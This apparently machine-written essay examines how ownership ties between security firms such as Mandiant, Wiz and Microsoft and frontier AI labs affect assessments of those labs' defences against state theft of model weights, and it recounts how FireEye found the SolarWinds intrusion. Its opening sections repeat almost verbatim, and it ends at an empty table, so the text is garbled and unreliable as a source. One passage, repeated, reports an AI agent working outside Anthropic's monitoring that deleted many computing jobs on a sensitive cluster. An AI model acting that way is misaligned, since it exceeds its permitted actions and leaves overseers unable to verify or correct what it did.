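# Ownership ties between threat-intelligence firms and frontier AI developers, and what they mean for security assessment

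## What it takes to judge a lab's defences against state hackers

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A threat-intelligence firm identifies hacking groups, learns how they operate, and sells that knowledge to the organisations they attack. Labs need outsiders with experience of government hackers to tell them, and everyone else, whether their defences would hold. Some of the firms with the longest experience now belong to companies that build or host frontier AI. Google, for example, has owned Mandiant since 2022 (Lennon, 2022, *Google Completes $5.4 Billion Acquisition of Mandiant*). The people best placed to judge a lab may therefore work for its competitor or shareholder.

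### What a state would be after

A lab defending itself against state hackers is mostly protecting a file. It contains the model weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, and a country that stole the weights could erase what may be years of a competitor's lead. Many of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with tasks such as cyberattacks are also in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would also be free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers towards caution.

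No confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights was known as of December 2025, according to that report. There is clearer evidence of demand for what the weights contain. In September 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, who used over 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic is an interested party, but three US security agencies made a similar charge against six China-based firms, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces only an imitation of the original model,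 which someone with the weights would have. Anthropic expects that closing off distillation will make theft of the weights more attractive, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading of the company's latest risk report on the security blog ai.rud.is.

An assessor therefore has to judge whether a patient and well-funded intruder could get in, stay hidden, and carry the weights out.

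Attackers don't always need a computer to get into a lab. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to US national security, published the standard work on the theft of model weights, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct routes of attack in it, according to the company's summary of the same title. Some of these routes involve people. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room.

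States differ from criminals most in staying hidden, since criminals usually have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom. Theft of weights suits a quiet intruder because copying leaves the original file unaltered. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that an advanced attacker could take the weights without anyone being aware. The defender has some natural advantage when the attacker tries to move the weights out, because the files are big and a lab can cap the rate at which data leaves its network. Anthropic lists such a cap among its controls. An assessor would want to know whether the cap covers every machine that holds a copy, because weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

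Nevo and colleagues sorted defences into five levels. A lab at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop criminal syndicates and some insiders, and one at level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the assessments. Reuters could not verify this (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times on the record that neither lab is "even fully" at level 3 (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

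*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection to RAND's method is reasonable, though Faisal's article, on a small news site, seems to be the only source for it. Anthropic had already conceded most of the substance. In its August risk report, it said its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel chains of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. It added that no frontier developer meets that bar. It also listed ten controls on its weights and redacted caveats on six of them, without indicating which six. Public documents give outsiders no further basis for judging those controls.

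### Four kinds of security work

People who talk about "having the security checked" may mean any of four jobs, and the four produce quite different knowledge.

Threat intelligence is knowledge of attackers. Analysts collect traces from past break-ins, cultivate sources, and try to work out who is responsible. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and later ran its parent company FireEye, told Congress that FireEye had more than 200 such analysts in over 20 countries (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). His statement is also the main source for the case below. A lab can learn from such analysts which groups will probably attack it and with what tools, but it learns nothing about its own network.

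After a break-in, incident responders establish what the intruder did, contain the damage and remove him. This is the only one of the four jobs that involves a real attacker inside a real victim's systems, and it yields the most trustworthy facts. But nobody calls in responders for an intrusion that nobody has noticed, and responders depend on the records the victim kept. Anthropic ran into the second problem in a case that involved no spy, when an AI agent working outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but cannot confirm it because there is no monitoring record to check, according to ai.rud.is. The deletions exposed the agent, but a competent thief of model weights would avoid deleting anything.

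In penetration testing, a hired team tries to break in with the owner's permission. A success shows that at least one route is open, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the defences are sound, because the testers have only a few weeks, a contract limits what they may touch, and they may not bribe or blackmail an employee. Even a short test can be useful. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But testers mostly imitate attacks they know. FireEye's testers used tools that mimicked many real attackers, but by Mandia's account none of the tools later stolen from the company contained a zero-day. A test with those tools would have left out zero-days, which Anthropic says it cannot yet defend against.

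An auditor compares an organisation with a written standard. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is one such standard for labs, developed with frontier labs and government partners to meet RAND's top security level. It is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. An auditor can check things that a break-in team never reaches, such as whether two people really must approve each use of the weights. The results depend on access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to have deep and secure access to non-public information, and they grade audits by how little the auditor has to take on the company's word. An audit at the highest of their four grades could rule out serious deception by the company, but they consider the top two grades infeasible for now. They also warn that a conclusion can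 become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. An auditor can also check only for the dangers that the standard's writers thought of.

Judging a lab's defences against state hackers takes both testing and standards. Testers need threat intelligence to know which attackers to imitate, and standards writers need to know which attacks have beaten other organisations' controls. Both kinds of knowledge come largely from incident response.

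### How FireEye found the SolarWinds intrusion

The best-documented example of experience helping defenders comes from FireEye. In late November 2020, its staff looked into an alert that someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, but the staff followed this one up, established that the employee had not registered the phone, and concluded that an intruder was in the network.

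Over the following weeks more than 100 people worked on the case almost around the clock. Early on they compared the traces with a catalogue the company had built from thousands of investigations over 17 years. Mandia testified that the comparison pointed to a foreign intelligence service. The intruders had tailored their tools to FireEye and used methods that defeat forensic examination. They targeted specific people and information, as if working from a list. On December 8 FireEye announced the breach and the theft of its testing tools, and released more than 500 countermeasures in case the thieves used the tools.

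FireEye still did not know how the intruders had got in. After exhausting nearly every other lead, its investigators turned to a server running software from SolarWinds, a Texas supplier, and converted the whole product back into readable code. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant said the job covered 50,000 lines of code, according to Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). The investigators found that SolarWinds' own updates contained a hidden implant that delivered malware. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published the means to detect the implant the next day. With Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy, it then triggered a switch in the code that stopped the malware from running, although this did not remove intruders from networks they had already entered.

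The spies had breached nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies, according to CyberScoop. Mandia told Congress that the victims learned of it only from law enforcement or a business partner. The spies got in through suppliers' updates, and an auditor checking that organisations installed those updates promptly would have passed the victims.

Most of the detail comes from Mandia, who had a service to sell, though the press accounts agree with him on the main sequence of events. The early recognition seems to me to be the lesson for labs. A team that had never dealt with an intelligence service might have cancelled the second phone, reset the password and closed the matter.

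## What it takes to judge a lab's defences against state hackers

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A threat-intelligence firm identifies hacking groups, studies how they operate, and sells that knowledge to the organisations they attack. Some of the firms with the longest experience of hackers who work for governments now belong to companies that build or host frontier AI. Google, for example, has owned Mandiant since 2022 (Lennon, 2022, *Google Completes $5.4 Billion Acquisition of Mandiant*). Labs need outsiders with that experience to tell them and everyone else whether their defences would hold. The people best placed to judge a lab may therefore work for one of its competitors or shareholders.

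### What a state would be after

A lab defending itself against state hackers is mostly protecting a file. The file holds the model weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, and a country that stole the weights could erase what may be years of a competitor's lead. Many of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, for example, are also built into the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. Thieves would also escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers towards caution, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

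That report's writers knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. There is clearer evidence of demand for what the weights contain. In September 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, who used over 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic is an interested party, but three US security agencies made a similar charge against six China-based firms, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Stolen weights would give a copier the original model instead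 of an imitation. Anthropic expects that closing off distillation will make theft more attractive, according to a close reading of its latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is.

Labs also hold know-how that isn't stored in any single file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can convey some of it. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A foreign intelligence service would want those discoveries whether or not it could get the weights.

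### What the assessor has to decide

The question for an assessor is whether a patient and well-funded intruder could get in, stay hidden, and carry the weights out.

Attackers can get into a lab without using a computer. The standard work on the problem, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), is by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to US national security. It identified 38 distinct routes of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Spies can also apply for jobs at a lab. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more, as Constantin (2026) noted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

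Spies differ from criminals most in their ability to stay hidden, since criminals often have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom. Stealing weights suits a quiet intruder because copying leaves the original file unaltered, and SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that an advanced attacker could take the weights without anyone noticing. The defender has some advantage when the intruder tries to move the weights out, because the files are big and a lab can cap the rate at which data leaves its network. Anthropic lists such a cap among its controls. An assessor would want to know whether the cap covers every machine that holds a copy, because weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own laptops, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI.

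Nevo and colleagues sorted defences into five levels. A lab at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop criminal syndicates, and one at level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not verify this. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper on the record that neither lab is "even fully" at level 3, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

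*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. If so, that is a reasonable complaint about method, but Anthropic had already conceded most of the substance. Its August risk report said its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel chains of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. It added that no frontier developer meets that bar. The report also listed ten controls on the company's weights and redacted caveats on six of them, without indicating which six. Outsiders relying on public documents therefore cannot tell which controls have caveats or what those caveats are.

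### Four kinds of security work

A company can hire outsiders to examine its security in four ways. People often confuse them, but the company learns quite different things from each.

Threat intelligence analysts study attackers by collecting traces from past break-ins, cultivating sources, and trying to work out who is responsible. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) told two committees of the US House of Representatives that FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, employed more than 200 of these analysts in over 20 countries. A lab can learn from such analysts which groups will probably attack it and with what tools, but it learns nothing about its own network from them.

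Incident responders work out what an intruder did, contain the damage and remove the intruder. Theirs is the only job on this list in which the assessor deals with a real attacker inside a victim's systems. But responders are called in only after someone notices an intrusion, and they depend on the records the victim kept. Missing records hampered Anthropic even in a case with no spy, when an AI agent working outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but, according to ai.rud.is, cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record to check. The agent was noticed because of the deletions, and a competent thief of model weights would avoid deleting anything.

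In penetration testing, a hired team tries to break in with the owner's permission. A successful break-in shows that at least one route is open, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the defences are sound, because testers have limited time, a contract that restricts what they may touch, and no permission to bribe or blackmail employees. Even a short test can be useful. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But testers mostly imitate attacks they know. FireEye's testers used tools that mimicked many real attackers, but by Mandia's account, none of the tools that intruders stole from the company in 2020 contained a zero-day. A test with those tools alone would have left out zero-days, which Anthropic says it cannot yet defend against.

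An auditor compares an organisation with a written standard. One such standard for labs is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier labs and government partners to meet RAND's top level. It adds to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. An auditor can check things that a break-in team never reaches, such as whether two people really must approve access to the weights, but one who keeps to the standard will check only for dangers that its writers thought of. How useful an audit is also depends on what the auditor gets to see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have deep and secure access to non-public information, and they grade audits partly by how little the auditor has to take on the company's word. At their highest grade the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company,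 but they consider the top two of their four grades infeasible for now. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change.

Judging a lab's defences against state attackers takes threat intelligence, testing and standards. Testers need intelligence to know which attackers to imitate, and standards writers need to know which attacks have defeated other organisations' controls. Much of that knowledge comes from incident response.

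### How FireEye found the SolarWinds intrusion

In late November 2020, FireEye's staff investigated an alert that someone had registered a second phone on an employee's account to receive login codes. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, but the staff followed up, learned that the employee had not registered the phone, and concluded that an intruder was in the network.

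Over the following weeks more than 100 people worked on the case almost around the clock. They compared the traces with a catalogue that the company had built from thousands of investigations over 17 years. Mandia testified that the comparison pointed to a foreign intelligence service. The intruders had tailored their tools to FireEye and used methods that counter forensic examination. They targeted particular people and information and did not go on "fishing expeditions". FireEye announced the breach on December 8. Because the intruders had reached its testing tools, it also released more than 500 countermeasures in case anyone used them.

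FireEye still did not know how the intruders had got in. After exhausting virtually every other lead, its investigators turned to a server running software from SolarWinds, a Texas supplier, and converted the whole product back into readable code. The job covered 50,000 lines, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant said in Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). The investigators found that SolarWinds's own updates contained an implant that delivered malware. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published the means to detect the implant the next day. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy then activated a kill switch in the malware, but this did not remove intruders from networks they had already entered.

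The spies had breached nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies, according to CyberScoop. Mandia told Congress that the victims learned of the breaches only when law enforcement or a business partner told them. The spies got in through suppliers' updates, so an auditor checking that the organisations installed those updates promptly would have passed them.

Most of the detail comes from Mandia, who had a service to sell, though press accounts agree with him on the main sequence of events. Recognising a state attacker early probably matters for labs too. A team that had never dealt with an intelligence service might have cancelled the second phone, reset the password and closed the matter.

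FireEye had more experience than almost anyone and still lost its tools. When it investigated the theft, it was searching its own network with its own recording software already in place, whereas an assessor at a lab sees what the lab allows. No theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed, so no firm has a public record of investigating one, and a firm's experience applies to labs by analogy.

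Labs can hire people with some of this experience. OpenAI made an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years its head of corporate security in August 2025, Constantin reports, and Anthropic has a former CIA deputy director on an advisory council. That should improve the labs' defences, but it gives outsiders no reason to trust those defences. Rosen thinks labs also need classified threat assessments from the US government, which no private firm can simply sell them.

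### Partner, rival or unconnected

An assessor can be a lab's partner, its rival, or unconnected to it. A partner's owner holds shares in the lab or supplies computing for its training, so it gains when the lab does well and the partner may be tempted to go easy. A rival's owner trains competing models, so it would gain from a harsh verdict. It might also gain from the visit itself, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that know-how leaks through screens and conversations, and an assessor on site is exposed to both. An unconnected firm has no stake beyond its fee.

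Mandiant's owner, Google, trains Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude, but Google is also one of Anthropic's big shareholders, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Mandiant is therefore both a rival and a partner to Anthropic. It is a rival to OpenAI and part of the same company as Google's own lab.

The kind of connection also matters. An ownership tie means that one company owns the other or holds shares in it, directly or through a parent. A tied firm is a security firm with an ownership tie to a frontier developer or to the cloud partner that supplies the developer's computing. A commercial tie involves a contract but no shareholding, as when the firm is the lab's customer, supplier or reseller, or gets early use of its models. Anthropic, for example, offers its Mythos 5 model only by invitation, through a programme for securing critical software. A security firm in that programme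 would have something to lose by offending Anthropic.

Owning shares in a lab creates a closer tie than most contracts do. In the first quarter of 2026 Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding, of which $12.3 billion came from an upward revaluation after a funding round. Bad news about Anthropic's security could lower that valuation and reduce Amazon's reported profits. A firm can also let a contract lapse before it takes on an assessment, whereas a subsidiary cannot drop its parent company. Still, a small firm that earns half its income from one lab may be less free to speak than a very large company with a minor shareholding, so the type of tie alone does not determine how strong the conflict of interest is.

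A lab that wants a credible assessment of its defences, or a government that has to rely on one, then needs to know whether to trust a firm with ownership ties to the lab, and whether anyone else could do the assessment.

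## Which security firms are tied to which AI developers

Google owns Mandiant and Wiz, and Microsoft has its own teams that track hackers and respond to security incidents. Both companies also train AI models, rent computing to other developers, and hold shares in other labs. The terms of these deals keep changing, so the figures below are dated. Many come from October and November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering (IPO) and had to publish a prospectus describing its largest shareholders and contracts.

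### How Mandiant came to belong to Google

Kevin Mandia founded Mandiant in 2004. It became widely known in February 2013, when it published *APT1*, a report that traced intrusions at more than 140 organisations to a unit of the Chinese army. FireEye, a maker of appliances that detect malware, bought it for about $1 billion in cash and shares at the end of that year.

Incident responders are well placed to tell a victim what to buy next, and under FireEye, Mandiant's responders worked for a company that sold security products. In 2021 FireEye sold its product business and the FireEye name to a group led by the private-equity firm Symphony Technology Group for $1.2 billion, and the remaining company took the name Mandiant. When it announced the sale, FireEye described the part it was keeping as "controls-agnostic" software and services, by which it meant that it would work with any maker's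 security products, such as firewalls and email filters, and favour none.

Mandiant stayed independent for about eleven months. In February 2022 news outlets reported that Microsoft was in talks to buy it. Google announced its own deal a month later and completed the purchase on September 12 for $5.4 billion, the price Lennon reported. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven weeks later, so probably few people at the time of the sale wondered whether Mandiant could fairly judge an AI lab that competed with its new parent. If Microsoft had bought it, Mandiant would now belong to a company that owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

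Google said in its press release, *Google Completes Acquisition of Mandiant* (2022), that Mandiant would keep its brand and join Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing. Mandiant had presented itself in 2021 as a firm with no products to favour, but it would now join Google Cloud in selling an "end-to-end security operations suite" to customers whether they kept their systems in the cloud or on their own premises. Google also quoted an Accenture executive who praised the companies' "commitment to multi-cloud", meaning a willingness to serve customers who use rival clouds. That is useful to a lab that rents from several suppliers, but it has no bearing on how Mandiant would treat a competitor of Google's. The release contains no commitment to keep Mandiant's findings separate from Google's commercial interests.

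Google has since divided Mandiant's work. By January 2025 it had combined Mandiant's intelligence analysts with its own Threat Analysis Group, which tracked government-backed attacks on Google's users, and was publishing their joint work as Google Threat Intelligence Group. The Mandiant name now mainly covers consulting (incident response, penetration testing and advice on preparedness), along with training and *M-Trends*, an annual report on the firm's investigations. A lab that hires Mandiant therefore gets consultants who draw on the knowledge of Google analysts who also defend Google and its products, including Gemini.

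### Wiz

In March 2025 Google agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion in cash, about six times what it paid for Mandiant, and completed the purchase in March 2026. Wiz, founded in 2020, sells software that connects to a customer's cloud accounts and looks for weaknesses such as unpatched programs, exposed passwords and storage that anyone on the internet can open. Google said Wiz would keep its name and continue to work with rival clouds, including Amazon's and Microsoft's.

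Wiz is less useful than Mandiant for judging whether a lab could withstand a foreign intelligence service. Its researchers study attacks on cloud systems, but its main business is finding weaknesses that attackers could use, while Mandiant's consultants have spent two decades finding intruders. Wiz is good at the narrower task of checking whether the cloud accounts that hold copies of the weights are set up as the lab believes. Its software also stays connected for as long as the customer pays, whereas a consultant leaves after a few weeks. A lab that uses Wiz therefore gives a Google subsidiary a continuing view of at least part of its cloud set-up, and the permissions the lab grants determine how much Wiz can see.

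### Microsoft as investigator and investor

Microsoft's threat-intelligence analysts track hundreds of hacking groups and name them after weather, such as Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds intrusion. A separate incident-response team helps customers after a break-in. Microsoft makes Windows and hosts email and logins for many organisations, so its analysts see far more attacks than an ordinary consultancy can. Both teams are departments of Microsoft rather than separate companies, so if they assessed a lab, Microsoft itself would be the assessor.

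Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest owners. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and later brought the total to more than $13 billion, according to *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito. Under the original deal, OpenAI could run only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and only Microsoft could supply OpenAI's technology to businesses. OpenAI later needed more computing than Microsoft could provide. After almost a year of difficult negotiations, the companies rewrote the deal in October 2025. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, and the original non-profit kept 26% of it.

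Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after that restructuring. Its share had fallen to 25% by June 2026 and 24% by September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch. Microsoft did not explain the decline, but it could have resulted from OpenAI issuing new shares to other investors.

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI bring in more than its OpenAI shares do, at least for now. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, about 11% of the total. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Microsoft's gain on its OpenAI investment in the same quarter was $207 million, Infobae reports. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September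 for earlier dealings, up from $6 billion in June.

Microsoft has not disclosed how the $10 billion divides between payment for computing and its share of OpenAI's sales. TechCrunch reports that this share is 20%, which neither company has confirmed. Ámbito, citing leaked documents, reported that Microsoft's net income from revenue sharing was $865.8 million for the first nine months of 2025, or under $300 million a quarter. This suggests that most of the money is now for computing, though OpenAI has grown considerably since then.

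Microsoft and OpenAI revised their terms again in April 2026. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner and OpenAI's products appear first on Azure, but OpenAI may now offer its services through other clouds, according to *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site. OpenAI must keep sharing revenue until 2030, up to a cap. In the October 2025 deal, it had also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. So even if Microsoft sold all its OpenAI shares, it would still have years of income that depended on OpenAI's success.

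Microsoft also competes with OpenAI. In August 2025 it released a test version of MAI-1, a large language model it trained itself, and that November it set up a team to pursue what it calls superintelligence. Few people would rank its models with those of the leading labs. The commercial rivalry is more immediate, since the two companies sell AI to many of the same businesses.

Microsoft has a smaller tie to Anthropic. In November 2025 it promised to invest up to $5 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, according to the business news site Caproasia. The full amount would have bought about 1.4% of Anthropic, before later investors diluted the share. Microsoft then committed another $1 billion to a private share sale alongside the IPO, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. Its total holding must be below 5%, because it does not appear in Anthropic's filing,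 which names only shareholders with 5% or more and those selling in the offering, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explains.

### What Google, Amazon and Nvidia own

When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to final prospectus figures cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion in the private sale.

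Anthropic's share price now matters somewhat even to a company of Google's size. A fall of less than 4% would reduce the value of Google's holding by more than Google paid for Mandiant, though the loss would be on paper and a Mandiant consultant might never think about it. Alphabet, Google's parent, has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake, and Amazon booked $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic.

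Neither company can vote with these shares. They are Class N stock, which becomes ordinary voting stock only when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through one special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, an article on a Kenyan news site. Google could not use its shares to make Anthropic hire Mandiant or to stop it from hiring another firm, but it would still gain or lose from the outcome.

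Amazon's stake in Anthropic could rise to 23.6% if it converted all of its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The terms allow conversion only while Amazon holds 12% or less, and Amazon chose not to waive that limit for the IPO. It already holds more than 12%, so it cannot convert the remaining notes for now, though Infobae notes that they still give Amazon an interest in Anthropic's growth. Google's stake is capped at 14.99%, which leaves it little room to increase its holding.

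Amazon has conditionally committed up to $15 billion more to Anthropic, and Google $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, which cites Bloomberg's reading of the October filing. An assessment that damaged Anthropic's business could conceivably make those targets harder to reach. If Anthropic missed them, Google would keep the $20 billion but own part of a weaker company.

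Amazon also has a threat-intelligence team, whose main job is to protect Amazon's cloud and cloud customers. If that team assessed Anthropic, it would have much the same conflict of interest as Mandiant, because Amazon builds competing models called Nova.

Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI labs train on, and it has invested in several of its customers. It promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025, Caproasia reports, and another $10 billion in the private sale a year later. Its stake is below the 5% at which Anthropic would have had to name it. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Nvidia would invest $30 billion in it and Amazon up to $50 billion, with most of Amazon's money subject to conditions. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, named Nvidia as an investor in January 2026, shortly before SpaceX acquired it.

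Nvidia has no incident-response business comparable with Mandiant's, so it doesn't appear as an assessor in the table below. Its holdings still complicate the search for an unconnected firm, because a security company in which Nvidia held shares would be indirectly linked to at least three competing labs. Whether such a remote link should matter is a question of degree, but it does not make a firm tied in the sense used here.

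### Who supplies the computing

When a lab rents computing, the cloud company guards the building, maintains the machines and runs the lowest layers of software, while the lab decides who may log in and what runs there. If a lab keeps its weights on Google's machines, an assessor from Mandiant, which Google owns, would be examining some of Google's own work when checking how well the weights are protected.

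Labs used to depend on one cloud supplier. OpenAI was the clearest case, since its original deal with Microsoft barred it from using any other cloud. It has since joined Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank in Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion of data centres, and in November 2025 it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. It also added Google as a cloud supplier in 2025, although Google trains a direct competitor to ChatGPT.

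Anthropic spreads its spending even more widely. Its filing lists contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceXAI and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, worth roughly $637 billion in total by Kahawatungu's count. Bloomberg counted $417 billion in commitments made since the end of 2025. Anthropic must pay much of this whether or not it uses the computing. It owes at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, Lichtenberg reports, and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times. The Google minimum rose by nearly $7 billion in under a month, from $114.5 billion in the October filing.

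SpaceXAI is on that list, so Anthropic rents computing from a rival lab. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) named SpaceX, which owns xAI, among the competitors that Anthropic was leading. Such a contract makes little difference to the choice of a security assessor unless SpaceX starts offering security assessments. But a full assessment of Anthropic would have to cover what it runs on SpaceX's machines and whether any copy of its model weights is there.

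Anthropic's commitment to Google averages a little under $17 billion a year over its term. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to Infobae, so at that rate the contract would be worth roughly 14% of the division's sales. The share in any given year could be quite different, because the payments may be uneven and the division is growing quickly. Still, Mandiant is part of that division, so its managers report to people for whom Anthropic is a very large customer.

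Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn fees from Anthropic's customers, many of which are businesses that buy Claude through an existing account with one of the three. According to Lichtenberg, such sales accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, four times their share in 2023. Anthropic's payments to its sales partners, which include the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year. Each of the three companies therefore has a reason to want customers to trust Claude, although each also sells alternatives to it.

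Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It added that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms, may learn things about its operations that help their own products, and may put their own need for computing ahead of Anthropic's. Companies write such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to list everything that could go wrong. Even so, these three companies already know a good deal about Anthropic. If Microsoft or Google's Mandiant assessed Anthropic's security, Microsoft or Google would also learn where its defences are weak.

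Meta and xAI rely more on their own data centres. But Meta agreed in August 2025 to pay Google more than $10 billion over six years for cloud computing, according to press reports, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that Meta would use Azure for some of its AI research. Microsoft has also had a commercial tie to xAI since May 2025, when it began selling access to Grok models through Azure.

### The ties in one table

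The table covers three possible assessors and five labs as of late November 2026. "Owner" means that the lab and the assessor belong to the same company. The other entries describe the relationship of the assessor's parent company to the lab, or Microsoft's own relationship where Microsoft is the assessor. "Rival" means that the parent company, or Microsoft, trains models that compete with the lab's. Entries based on older announcements are followed by the year of the announcement.

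| Assessor | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
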